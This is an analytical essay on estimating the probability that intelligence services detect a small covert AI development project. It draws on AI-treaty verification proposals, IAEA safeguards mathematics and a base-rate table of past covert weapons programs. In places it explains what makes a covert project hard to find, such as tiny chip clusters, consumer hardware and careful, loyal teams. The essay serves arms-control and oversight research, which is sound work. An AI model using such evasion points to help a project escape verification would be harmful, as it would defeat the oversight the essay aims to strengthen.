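# Estimating the Probability That Intelligence Services Detect a Small AI Project

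## Small AI projects and the ways they can be noticed

Intelligence services look for things that other governments and private groups keep secret, especially weapons programs. Since about 2009, a small literature on AI safety and arms control has examined whether they could also find a secret attempt to build very capable AI. Small attempts are harder to find. One example would be a three-year project with about twenty researchers and a few hundred specialised chips, in a country whose government either runs the project or doesn't know about it. What is the chance that a foreign intelligence service discovers it before the three years are over?

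A low-infrastructure AI project is an effort to build highly capable AI with a small staff and so little hardware that it doesn't need a large data center. "Highly capable" covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the intellectual work of a skilled person, and superintelligence, which would outdo people at nearly all intellectual work.

### Computing power and how to count it

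Training an AI model takes a very large amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the amount of work in a computation, and FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. Chips differ in speed, so analysts often convert hardware into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same performance. The H100 is a data-center processor from 2022 that performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The conversion is rough because a chip's useful speed also depends on the number format and on how quickly it can fetch data from memory.

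If the project above runs 300 H100s at 40% of their top speed for three years (about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds), it will perform 300 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 9.5 × 10⁷, or roughly 10²⁵, FLOP.

The leading companies' largest data centers hold more than a hundred thousand chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so a hundred thousand of them need up to 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, while three hundred need up to 210 kilowatts. A site with a hundred thousand chips also requires substations, construction crews and very large orders from a handful of suppliers, so it can be found without espionage.

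Even for large projects, though, searching for buildings may be the wrong approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through the supply chain instead of relying on spotting secret data centers. Chips are easier to track because few firms make them. A search for large buildings could also miss a project if advances in distributed training let many modest sites act as one large one.

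### Why little hardware might be enough

Most people who work on AI safety expect powerful AI to come from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, which owe much of their progress to more computing power. If they are right, a team with 300 chips will probably not build anything that the big companies have not already built. Steven Byrnes (2025), a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*, though by his own count more than 95% of the field disagrees with him. He thinks that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that somebody will eventually find a different, "brain-like" kind of algorithm. He guesses that both training this algorithm from scratch and running it would take about one consumer gaming graphics card. Once the method was widely known, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence,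 and knowing the location of every giant data center would help a government only marginally.

Byrnes takes the human cortex to be more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across some 100 million similar units. The genome that specifies the brain is small, yet this one design, without modification, took people from living on the savannah to building rockets. He concludes that a fairly simple method exists and that nobody has worked it out yet.

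The hardware figure comes from Byrnes's earlier essay, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and Byrnes estimates that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ signals cross them each second. Counting one FLOP per signal, he gets a conservative upper bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card. In January 2023 he gave a 75% probability that one PC with that card could run human-level AI at human speed, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient.

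The dispute is mainly about how much computation it takes to train a system, rather than to run one. Byrnes points out that bringing up a child to be a twenty-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, has suggested that for AI the same ratio might be several hundred million. With Byrnes's ratio, training takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, and the 300 chips could do it more than 150 times over in three years. With a ratio of 300 million, it takes around 10³⁰ FLOP, nearly 100,000 times what those chips can deliver in that time, and the small project could succeed only by starting from a model that someone else has trained.

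The main doubt about the claim is that nobody has the algorithm, as Byrnes acknowledges. He thinks that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with scale. Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on brains and computing, puts training nearer to 1,000 graphics cards because of memory limits. A commenter on the 2023 essay objected that the brain's operations are highly sparse, which makes a graphics card a poor match for them. Byrnes later raised his estimate of what an adult brain stores from 10 gigabytes to as much as 100, well over the 16 gigabytes of memory he had assumed for the card, but he kept his headline probabilities. A reply to *Foom & Doom 1* argued that developers could combine a new method with LLMs and with more imitation of human data, which would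 make progress more gradual. Gradual progress would probably favour the large and visible companies.

Much of Byrnes's argument survives these objections. Even if his figure for running the system is a thousand times too low, the system would need only 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or 100 H100e. The 108 people who had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus when he wrote gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷, which is 300 H100s at full speed. Detection therefore depends on whether the system can be trained with little compute, which is unknown, rather than on whether it can run on a gaming card. The need for a new idea gives little assurance that such a training method is far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that what matters is how much of a new paradigm AGI would require. Its list of the discoveries behind current systems has one in 1967, the next in 2010, and three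 more by 2024.

### Three kinds of violator

A secret project matters most where rules forbid it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving current AI applications in use. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines how governments could check compliance with the treaty's restrictions on research, and considers three kinds of violator.

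Covert state projects are very good at security, may have secret data centers, and may be unknown to the people who verify the agreement. Scher compares them to a secret Manhattan Project. Established companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek are highly competent at building AI, generally obey the law, and are already known to everyone. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources may be ideologically motivated. If they made any progress, it would be slow or come through a new paradigm.

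Inspectors, auditors and software can help a verifier learn what a known company's staff and chips are doing, but they can't be used on a project that nobody has heard of. The question of detection therefore concerns small covert state projects and independent groups. An estimate has to treat the two differently, because a state can vet and protect its people and has its own counterintelligence service. A group of academics has none of these protections, but it may be so small that there is hardly anything to find. Scher considers clusters of fewer than eight H100e effectively undetectable, though they are enough for a good deal of research on algorithms.

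### How a service learns of a project

Human sources are people who know something about a project and tell a foreign service, whether or not they realise whom they are talking to. A case officer may recruit a member of the team, or hear something useful from a former colleague or a supplier. People can report what a project is for, which matters a lot for AI projects because servers look the same whatever they are running. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research in the coming years, which would leave fewer people who could become sources.

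Signals intelligence is the interception of calls, messages and network traffic. Both the content and the pattern of who contacts whom can reveal a project. Interception works much better when an agency has a name to start from, so Scher separates monitoring known high-risk people from searching for unknown ones, where the agency must first work out who is likely to be doing the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that this group numbers anywhere from thousands, counting technical staff at frontier companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. They give tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. An agency can keep some kind of file on that many people, but it cannot physically follow them all.

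Satellites and aircraft photograph construction, power lines and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors detect waste heat. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the usual process for finding undeclared nuclear sites. National agencies volunteer tips from their spies and satellites to international inspectors, who combine the tips with their own limited information, choose a suspect site and investigate it. A small AI project offers much less to photograph. Scher notes that chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips.

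An intelligence service can use financial and trade records, such as bank transfers, customs declarations and chip makers' sales ledgers, to learn that somebody is renting AI chips or hiring specialists without an obvious business reason. These records reveal far more about data-center chips than about consumer hardware. Byrnes cites a report that customers had bought 130,000 RTX 4090 cards by early 2023, apparently mostly for home gaming PCs.

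Open sources are materials anyone can read, such as papers, patents, shared code, job advertisements and conference programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency systematically collects scientific literature as part of its nuclear safeguards, and Scher thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. Some people who defied a ban as a matter of principle might even publish their results. If a team keeps quiet, open sources mostly help an agency draw up its list of capable people.

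The last source is volunteers, who approach a government or an inspectorate without being recruited. They are hard to predict because their motives vary from conscience to money to a quarrel with the boss, but one volunteer from inside can settle a question that years of satellite images could not. Scher suggests offering secure channels, asylum that extends to the family, and rewards modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program. That program gives informants 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Of the 28 mechanisms in his catalogue, he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective against covert projects.

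That ranking is a judgment, and Scher attaches no probability to it. Past weapons programs are the obvious place to look for one, since agencies tried to detect them with many of the same methods.

### Where the question comes from, and why it needs a number

The link between AI and arms control goes back to *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009). The paper discusses the argument that machines at least as capable as skilled humans might design their own successors too fast for people to deliberate, and the calls for regulation to slow such work down. An essay on AI arms races from the Center on Long-Term Risk cites the paper when discussing private developers who try to stay underground long enough to succeed, and adds that better government surveillance makes this less likely to work. The abstract of a follow-up (Shulman, 2011) lists additional barriers to verification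 and enforcement among the ways a race for AI might differ from the race for the atomic bomb.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses whether governments would see an intelligence explosion coming. Bostrom thought projects that need a lot of physical capital would be easier to monitor than AI research, which a person can do on an ordinary computer. He also thought an agency could easily identify most of the capable individuals from their papers, degrees and contacts. Both points have held up well, but the first makes detection less likely and the second makes it more likely. Neither Bostrom nor Shulman gave a probability of detection.

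A treaty needs something closer to that. Consider a would-be violator who gains G from finishing the project unnoticed and loses F if a service catches it in time. With a probability p of being caught, the expected result is (1 − p)G − pF, and cheating stops paying only when p is greater than G/(G + F). If the prize and the penalty are equally large, a probability just above one half will do. If the prize is nine times the penalty, p has to exceed 90%. People who want such a treaty generally believe that the prize is enormous, which means that they need either very severe penalties or very good detection. (Many researchers would comply anyway. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would cut the total effort in frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and the formula is about whoever remains.)

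States that comply with an agreement also need an estimate of the probability of detection. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* criticises a proposal under which the United States and China would each sabotage any bid by the other for dominance in AI. The threat works only if each can see what the other is building, and the article argues that both are prone to miss it. The estimate should also account for timing, since discovering a three-year project in its fourth year is of very little use. An article in War on the Rocks asks whether detection would come soon enough to be useful.

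*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes a passage in which Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman observe that the transparency that reassures one side about the other's compliance may also expose weaknesses that the first side could exploit in a war. Governments could leave most laboratories alone if intelligence services would find nineteen out of twenty small projects in time by their ordinary methods. If the services would find only one in five, governments would have to choose between far more intrusive inspection and a treaty that small projects could break at little risk.

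## What a probability of detection measures

Suppose an analyst says that an intelligence service has a 14% chance of detecting a small AI project. Nobody can check that figure or compare it with another analyst's without knowing who is looking, what counts as detection, how long the service has, and how sure it must be before it considers the project detected. Two analysts who agree on every fact can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more if they define these conditions differently.

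### Who finds what, and how surely

The table uses the earlier example of a project with twenty researchers, 300 H100s and three years of work ahead, and one foreign service looking for such projects. The figures in the table are invented, and only the differences between them matter.

| Level | What the service has | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | A fact that doesn't fit, such as a small firm with no product that owns 300 data-center chips | 70% |
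| Suspected group | A named set of people who might be doing forbidden research | 28% |
| Identified project | A judgment, at a stated level of confidence, that these people are running a covert AI project | 14% |
| Proof for others | Evidence that would persuade other governments, and that the service can afford to show them | 4% |

Each figure after the first is calculated from the one above it. The service has a 70% chance of noticing something odd. If it does, it has a 40% chance of tracing the oddity to the team, which gives 28%. Half of the time it can then establish what the team is doing, and in 30% of those cases it ends up with evidence it can share. The figures can only fall down the table, because a service that reaches one level has also met the conditions for every level above it. It doesn't have to go through the levels in order, though. A volunteer from inside the team could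 take a service from knowing nothing about the project to identifying it in one afternoon.

"Detection" is best used to mean that a service has identified the project. An anomaly is only a reason to look further, and a government can act on its own without proof that would convince others. For AI, getting from an anomaly to an identification is likely to be the hard part. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that without a rival's cooperation, a state can learn the broad shape of the rival's investments in chips and power but can't reliably learn in detail what the rival is computing.

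The probability of detection also depends on whose knowledge counts. If five allied services share what they learn, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one of them identifies the project, which will usually be higher than 14%. If the service that finds the project keeps quiet to protect a source, a treaty's inspectors may not learn of it, so the chance that they know about the project is lower.

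The probability of detection and confidence are easy to confuse because both are percentages. The 14% is a forecast of how likely the service is to reach a judgment at all, while confidence is how sure its analysts are when they reach it. If the service counts a project as identified once its analysts are 80% sure, it might identify 14% of such projects. With a threshold of 60% it might identify 20% of them, and with a threshold of 95% only 7%. A lower threshold also produces more false alarms.

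### From a detection rate to a probability

The three-year limit in the table doesn't show how quickly detection tends to happen. The simplest model represents this speed with a detection rate λ, the chance per unit of time that the service finds a project it has not yet found. Suppose λ is 0.05 a year and never changes.

If the service got one chance a year, the project would stay hidden for a year with probability 0.95 and for three years with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the chance of detection would be 14.3%. But a service can find a project on any day of the year, so shorter intervals are more accurate. With months, the project stays hidden with probability (1 − 0.05/12)³⁶, and the chance of detection is 13.96%. Cutting the time t into n ever smaller intervals makes (1 − λt/n)ⁿ approach exp(−λt), which gives the general formula:

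P(detection by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

For λ = 0.05 a year and t = 3 years, the probability of detection is 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%, which is the table's figure for an identified project. It is 4.9% over one year and 39% over ten. The mean detection lag is 1/λ, or twenty years. When λt is small, the probability is close to λt, but it grows more slowly as λt increases. A rate ten times as high, 0.5 a year, therefore gives only 78% over three years.

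If the rate is constant, a project that has stayed secret for ten years is exactly as likely to be discovered in the next year as one that started yesterday. Real rates change over time. They can rise as a project adds people or as members leave and talk, and they can fall once the conspicuous purchases are over.

When the rate changes over time, its accumulated total replaces λt in the formula. Suppose the rate is 0.02 in the first year, 0.05 in the second and 0.08 in the third. These add up to 0.15, so the chance of detection over three years is still 13.9%. The chance after one year is 2.0%, compared with 4.9% at the constant rate. If the same three rates come in the opposite order, the one-year chance is 7.7%. The falling rate is therefore better for a service that wants to find projects early, even though the three-year chance is the same.

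The average rate can also fall even if no single project's rate does. Suppose half of all projects are careless, with a rate of 0.5 a year, and half are careful, with a rate of 0.01. The average starts at 0.255. After five years the service has found most of the careless projects, so the average among the remaining projects is about 0.05.

Putting this mixture's average rate into the formula overstates the chance of detection. A rate of 0.255 for every project gives a 53% chance of detection in three years. The correct figure is 40%, because the service can find each careless project only once, and a very high rate for those projects doesn't make it more likely to find the careful ones. An analyst who is unsure about λ for a single project should likewise average the probabilities instead of the rates.

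### Timely detection

Timely detection means detection before the project is complete, or before some earlier point after which a government could no longer stop it. The completion date is uncertain too. The simplest model has a constant completion rate μ, so the mean time to completion is 1/μ.

At time t, the project is both unfinished and undetected with probability exp(−λt) × exp(−μt), which equals exp(−(λ + μ)t). The chance that detection comes in the next short interval dt is then λdt. Adding this up over all times gives

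P(detection before completion) = ∫ λ exp(−(λ + μ)t) dt = λ/(λ + μ),

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. In other words, one of the two events has to happen first, and each has a share of the chance in proportion to its rate.

With λ = 0.05 a year and a mean of four years to completion, μ is 0.25 and the chance of timely detection is 0.05/0.30, or about 17%. A project that takes exactly four years would give 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%, so the model of completion makes little difference here, though it could matter more in other cases. A constant completion rate suits a team waiting for one good idea better than a team working through a schedule, because it allows for success in the first month.

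Governments also need time to act. If a response takes a year, they have to detect the project at least a year before it is completed. In this model, that requirement multiplies the chance by exp(−μ), which is 0.78 here, and lowers it from 17% to 13%.

The formula also gives the detection rate needed to deter the would-be violator described earlier, for whom cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection exceeds G/(G + F), where G is the prize and F is the penalty. Since that chance is λ/(λ + μ), deterrence requires λ/μ > G/F. If the prize is nine times the penalty, the detection rate has to be more than nine times the completion rate. For a project with a mean of four years to completion, that threshold is 2.25 a year, which is 45 times the rate in the example and corresponds to a mean detection lag of a little over five months.

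### Several sources at once

A service can learn about a project in several ways, and its overall chance of detecting the project depends on how correlated they are. Suppose informants, intercepted messages and trade records each have a 10% chance of revealing the project within three years. If the three are independent, the project stays hidden only when all of them fail, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so the combined chance of detection is about 27%. If they always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is still 10%.

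(The same sum works with rates. A 10% chance over three years corresponds to a rate of 0.035 a year, and the rates of independent channels add, so three of them make 0.105 a year and again 27%.)

Real channels usually lie in between. A team that chooses its members carefully is probably careful about its messages and purchases too. A service that pays no attention to a country will have neither informants nor good interception there. One channel can also help another. A tip from a supplier gives the people who intercept messages a name to start from, so both channels tend to succeed in the same cases.

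The effect can be large. Suppose that four projects in five are careful and one is careless, and that each channel has a 2% chance of detecting a careful project and a 42% chance of detecting a careless one. Each channel still detects 10% of projects on average. Together, the three channels detect 6% of the careful projects and 80% of the careless ones, or 21% overall. Adding more channels of the same quality would mostly produce extra evidence about careless projects that the service would have found anyway.

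Proposals for verifying AI agreements also rely on independence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "largely independent" layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of chips over several months. Three depend on hardware in or around the chips, and three depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. To detect a small covert project, a verifier would have to rely mostly on the layers that depend on people, which look less independent than the others. According to the paper, the effectiveness of all three is unclear, whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. A small team of true believers would weaken both at once, and would also be harder for a foreign service to recruit from.

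### The numbers that nuclear inspectors use

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the best-developed practice of quantifying detection. Its inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, call detection probability the agency's primary measure of effectiveness when it verifies stocks and flows of material. It is usually defined as the probability of identifying at least one defective item if a state has diverted one "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. The agency sets this quantity at 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, at 25 kg of uranium-235.

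In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) gives 20%, 50% and 90% as the common low, medium and high levels of desired detection probability. The false alarm probability is generally small, for example 1%. The 2001 edition had only the 20% and 90% levels, and a false alarm probability of 5% or less. The agency chooses these figures as targets when it plans inspections, and they don't measure how often it has caught anyone.

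The 2001 edition also gives goals for timeliness:

- one month for plutonium already separated from spent fuel, fresh highly enriched uranium and similar material
- three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is still inside irradiated fuel
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation first, such as low-enriched uranium

The agency can allow more time in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear activity. The goals roughly track how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a weapon, which is the same comparison as between λ and μ. But for plutonium that is already metal, the agency estimates 7–10 days, so a state could finish well within the one-month goal.

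The 90% comes from sampling. Suppose a store holds N = 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each. To divert 8 kg, a state has to empty at least D = 4 of them. An inspector who opens n cans at random misses any given empty can with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all of them with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. Setting this equal to the acceptable probability of non-detection, β, and solving for n gives the agency's formula:

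n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and the inspector has to open 44 cans. A 50% chance requires 16 cans, and a 20% chance requires 6. These figures hold only if the inspector recognises an empty can on opening it. If the measurement identifies only 80% of empty cans, opening 44 gives about an 83% chance of detection instead of 90%. The IAEA therefore separates the probability of selecting a defective item from the probability of identifying it, and warns that the detection probability an inspection achieves can be lower than the one the agency chose.

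Three facts make this calculation possible. The state has declared how many cans there are. The significant quantity fixes the smallest diversion that matters. The inspector picks the cans at random, so the probability doesn't depend on guessing what the state will do. None of these facts holds for a secret AI project. Nobody has a list of sites that includes it, researchers still dispute how little hardware would be enough, and an intelligence service can't draw at random from everything that might be happening in a country.

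### Routes that nobody has declared

The IAEA has faced the same difficulty with secret nuclear sites. It uses acquisition path analysis, a structured way to list the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon. One route might begin with spent fuel from a declared reactor and end at a secret plant. The analysis does not consider whether the state intends to use any of these routes.

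Listner, Canty and colleagues turn this into a calculation in *Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, a paper for the IAEA's 2014 *Symposium on International Safeguards*. They draw a network in which the nodes are forms of material and the links are processes, such as diversion from a declared plant, misuse of one, undeclared import, or work in a clandestine facility. Experts grade each link for difficulty, time and cost, and software then finds every plausible route. A route stays undetected only if every measure fails at every step, so they multiply the probabilities of non-detection. This assumes the failures are independent, which has the problems described above. They then work out whether the state would gain by cheating, much as in the deterrence condition, and count false alarms as a loss for both sides.

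The inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose inspectors miss a diversion from a declared site 10% of the time, and miss the two secret steps that follow 80% and 90% of the time. The whole route then stays hidden with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 7%. A different route with only the two secret steps stays hidden 72% of the time. A sensible violator would prefer the second route, and both figures used to calculate its 72% are guesses. Listner and colleagues call quantifying such figures "an unsolved task", and note that many people had considered it impossible. They think somebody has to try anyway, because an agency that can't estimate how likely it is to find secret sites can't justify how it splits its budget between searching for them and ordinary inspections.

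The paper suggests four ways to estimate the probability of detecting a secret site. The simplest is analogy. Inspectors at declared sites miss 10% of diversions when every measure is in place, so this method assumes a 90% chance of detection at secret sites too. If the agency applies only half of its measures, the method halves that chance to 45%. The paper acknowledges that this is nearly impossible to validate. I think the problem is more serious, because the 10% comes from counting cans of material at declared sites, and inspectors can't do that at a site they haven't found.

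The paper's Bayesian approach starts from a list of indicators, with the probability that each would appear with and without a secret activity under way. A simulated analyst raises the alarm when the evidence pushes the probability of the activity past a threshold, and the simulation shows how often real activity goes undetected. This at least forces experts to say what they would expect to see. It also requires a prior probability that the state is cheating. An agency that has to treat all its members alike would have to use the same prior for every country, which the paper concedes is hardly realistic.

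Another approach divides an intelligence agency's work into five stages: planning, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. Success through any one channel is enough for detection, but every stage has to work, so a good source is worth little if nobody reads the report. If each stage independently fails 10% of the time, the agency misses 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of what it should have found. To use this approach, the analyst has to estimate five unknown probabilities instead of one.

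In practice, the IAEA seems to have avoided the question. According to *Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, the agency's presentations suggested that it would define its targets for undeclared activities by how often it carries out analyses and field visits, which measures effort. *How Much is Enough?* tries to use the mathematical theory of search to decide how much effort is sufficient, but so far only qualitatively.

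The remaining suggestion from Listner and colleagues is to count past cases and estimate the probability of non-detection as the number of undetected violations divided by the number of all violations. Of the four suggestions, only this one rests on actual events. Listner and colleagues worry that there are few cases. The count also misses any violation that nobody detected at the time, unless it later came to light in some other way, such as through a confession or an opened archive.

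## How often past covert weapons programs were found

To turn past cases into a base rate, an analyst needs to know when each program started, when somebody first suspected it, and when somebody became sure. These dates are hardest to get for small programs that ended before anyone noticed them. The best-documented example is a set of experiments in which a few South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich uranium. Nobody outside the country is publicly known to have identified the work while it was going on, and it became known only because South Korea declared it in 2004.

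### South Korea's laser experiments

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. In atomic vapor laser isotope separation, a laser tuned to uranium-235 strips electrons from those atoms in a hot vapor, and an electric field pulls the charged atoms onto a collector plate. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI), a government laboratory, had been developing the method for other metals. *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) reports that the original purpose was to separate an isotope of gadolinium that absorbs neutrons.

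The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) is the main record of South Korea's uranium enrichment experiments. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) evaporated uranium in 1993 and 1994, studied how it absorbs light from 1994 to 1996, and ran the enrichment experiments in early 2000. The scientists started with 3.5 kg of uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of about 10% and a peak of 77%. It contained about 0.02 grams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity. KAERI's president told the Los Angeles Times that the amount was "so small it's almost invisible" (*Enriched Uranium Was Only Tiny Amount, S. Korea Says*).

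South Korea told the IAEA that some 14 scientists took part and that only KAERI's president had authorized their work. Kang and colleagues put the number at four or five. Both figures may be right, since South Korea's covers at least ten experiments over seven years, while Kang's covers only the enrichment runs in 2000. Kerr, in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, quotes a diplomatic source in Vienna who doubted that the government was unaware of the work, since it took place in government facilities.

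In 1978, Kerr reports, the CIA noted that South Korea's purchases of laser systems suggested a "limited" program of laser isotope separation, but it had "no evidence" of any experiments with uranium. KAERI first evaporated uranium for this work fifteen years later. South Korea made the method work in 2000, but a 2001 article from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in the Institute for Science and International Security's *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, said that people had regarded it as too difficult for a typical middle-income country.

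In December 2002 and April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser center, and South Korea refused. Inspectors visited in March 2004 but could not take samples, and officials still insisted that the laser program used no nuclear material. By then South Korea had ratified the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to declare much more of its nuclear work and gives inspectors wider access. Kang and colleagues think that KAERI confessed to its ministry in June 2004 because it expected environmental samples to expose the experiments anyway. The government told the IAEA in August, eleven years after the first uranium test and four years after the last experiment.

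Three other undeclared activities became known at about the same time. From 1979 to 1981, KAERI had tried to enrich uranium chemically, which it admitted after the agency asked about something in the open literature. In the 1980s, KAERI had made about 154 kg of uranium metal, some of which went into the laser experiments. In 1982, a small group had separated a tiny amount of plutonium from irradiated uranium in a reactor building in Seoul.

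The plutonium case shows how long it can take to get from an anomaly to an identification. IAEA inspectors found two suspicious particles in samples from the building in November 1997. The agency was cautious because the technique was still new to it, and South Korea admitted nothing when the two sides first discussed the matter in 1999. New results confirmed the finding in October 2003, and South Korea acknowledged the experiment in March 2004, more than six years after the first physical evidence and almost 22 years after the experiment. American intelligence officials may have known something much earlier, since Kang and colleagues mention rumors among them dating back to the early 1980s.

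### Thirteen programs

The table lists the laser experiments with twelve other programs. "First suspicion" means an outside service or inspectorate had reason to suspect this particular program or site. "Confirmation" means it was confident the program existed, which is close to the earlier definition of detection.

| Program | Staff | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
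| Manhattan Project, as seen from Moscow | Over 100,000 at its peak | 1942 | 1942 | 1943 | Spies in Britain and the United States |
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1,000 or more | 1958 | 1958–60 | 1960 | Aerial photographs and diplomatic reports |
| India's first nuclear device, as seen from London | Under 100 | 1972 | None in time | 1974 | The test itself |
| Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program | Tens of thousands | 1973–74 | 1979–80 | 1989 | An anthrax outbreak, then a defector |
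| South Africa's nuclear weapons | Hundreds | 1974 | 1977 | 1993, after it had ended in 1989 | Satellite photographs of a test site, then the president's announcement |
| South Korea's nuclear weapons program | A few dozen weapon designers | 1974 | By 1976 | By 1976 | Probably its attempts to buy nuclear plants abroad |
| Iraq's electromagnetic uranium enrichment | Thousands | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | A defector and inspections after the Gulf War |
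| South Korea's laser enrichment | 4 to 14 | 1993 | 2002, after it had ended in 2000 | 2004 | The government's declaration |
| Sarin production by Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect | Dozens | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | Chemical traces, then the Tokyo subway attack |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | No reliable figure | 2000–01 | 2002 | 2003 | An exile group, then inspectors |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | No reliable figure | 2001 | 2005–06 | 2007 | Satellite images, then photographs from inside |
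| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | No reliable figure | 2006–07 | 2006–09 | 2009 | Western intelligence services |
| North Korea's centrifuge hall at Yongbyon | No reliable figure | 2009 | None known | 2010 | North Korea showed it to American visitors |

Some of the dates are better sourced than others. The row on the laser experiments is based on the IAEA's investigation, and Kerr gives the dates of South Korea's earlier weapons program and the CIA's estimate of its design team. The dates for India come from *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which compares declassified American, British and West German assessments. Iran Watch gives the year Fordow was exposed. The remaining entries are commonly reported dates and rough staff sizes that were not checked against documents for this calculation, and some dates could be off by a year or two.

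Even with perfect sources, deciding what counts as suspicion would take judgment. In 1969 British intelligence promised its government six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, but said India could probably hide the preparations for a simple demonstration. India restarted work on a device in 1972. In December 1973 the British assessors wrote that India was "very well placed to make a simple device" and might develop one for peaceful purposes. India tested one in May 1974. The assessors were right about what India could do, but they hadn't found the project, so their assessment is not counted as suspicion in the table.

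### From the table to a rate

Nine programs were confirmed, not counting those that became certain only through a test, a confession or a guided tour. Their detection lags total 44 years, an average of 4.9 years each. This simple average is too short because it leaves out the other four programs, which ran for years without anyone confirming them.

Those four cases are censored, meaning that each gives only a lower bound on the detection lag. South Africa's program ran for fifteen years and ended before the president announced it, so its lag is longer than fifteen years. The laser experiments lasted seven years, India worked on the device for two, and the North Korean hall was about a year old when North Korea showed it to visitors.

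With a constant detection rate λ, a program found after t years contributes λ exp(−λt) to the probability of the whole record, and a censored program contributes exp(−λt). Multiplying these for d detections and a total of T years at risk gives

λᵈ exp(−λT),

which is largest when λ = d/T. The best estimate is therefore the number of detections divided by all the years during which a detection could have happened, including the years of the programs that stayed hidden.

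The table gives ranges for some dates. Taking the earliest start and the latest discovery, and counting the Soviet discovery of the Manhattan Project as half a year, the results are:

| | Detections | Years at risk | Rate per year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First suspicion | 10 | 44.5 | 0.22 | 49% |
| Confirmation | 9 | 69 | 0.13 | 32% |

The mean lag to confirmation is 69/9, or 7.7 years, instead of 4.9.

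Nine detections are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Nine or more would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true average number over 69 years were 4.1, and nine or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time if it were 17.1. Dividing both averages by 69 gives a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.25 detections a year, or a 16% to 52% chance of confirmation within three years. For first suspicion, the interval is 0.11 to 0.41 a year, or a 28% to 71% chance within three years.

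The real uncertainty is wider than these intervals, which assume that the cases are independent and share one rate. Two cases are Iranian and two are South Korean, so each pair partly reflects the same security services and the same foreign interest. Biopreparat and South Africa account for 31 of the 69 years.

The rate also depends on how individual cases are classified. If the 1977 photographs of South Africa's test site count as confirmation, there are ten detections in 57 years and the rate rises to 0.18. If Iraq is treated as a censored case because inspectors could get in only after a coalition defeated it in a war, the rate falls to 0.12.

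The figures also mix timely detection with detection that came too late. In seven of the thirteen cases, the outside service was sure before the program had produced its intended output. All seven involved large sites or conspicuous purchases abroad. Other programs were found late. Biopreparat had been running for about sixteen years when its defector arrived in Britain, and the Japanese police raided Aum Shinrikyo's sarin plant only after the subway attack.

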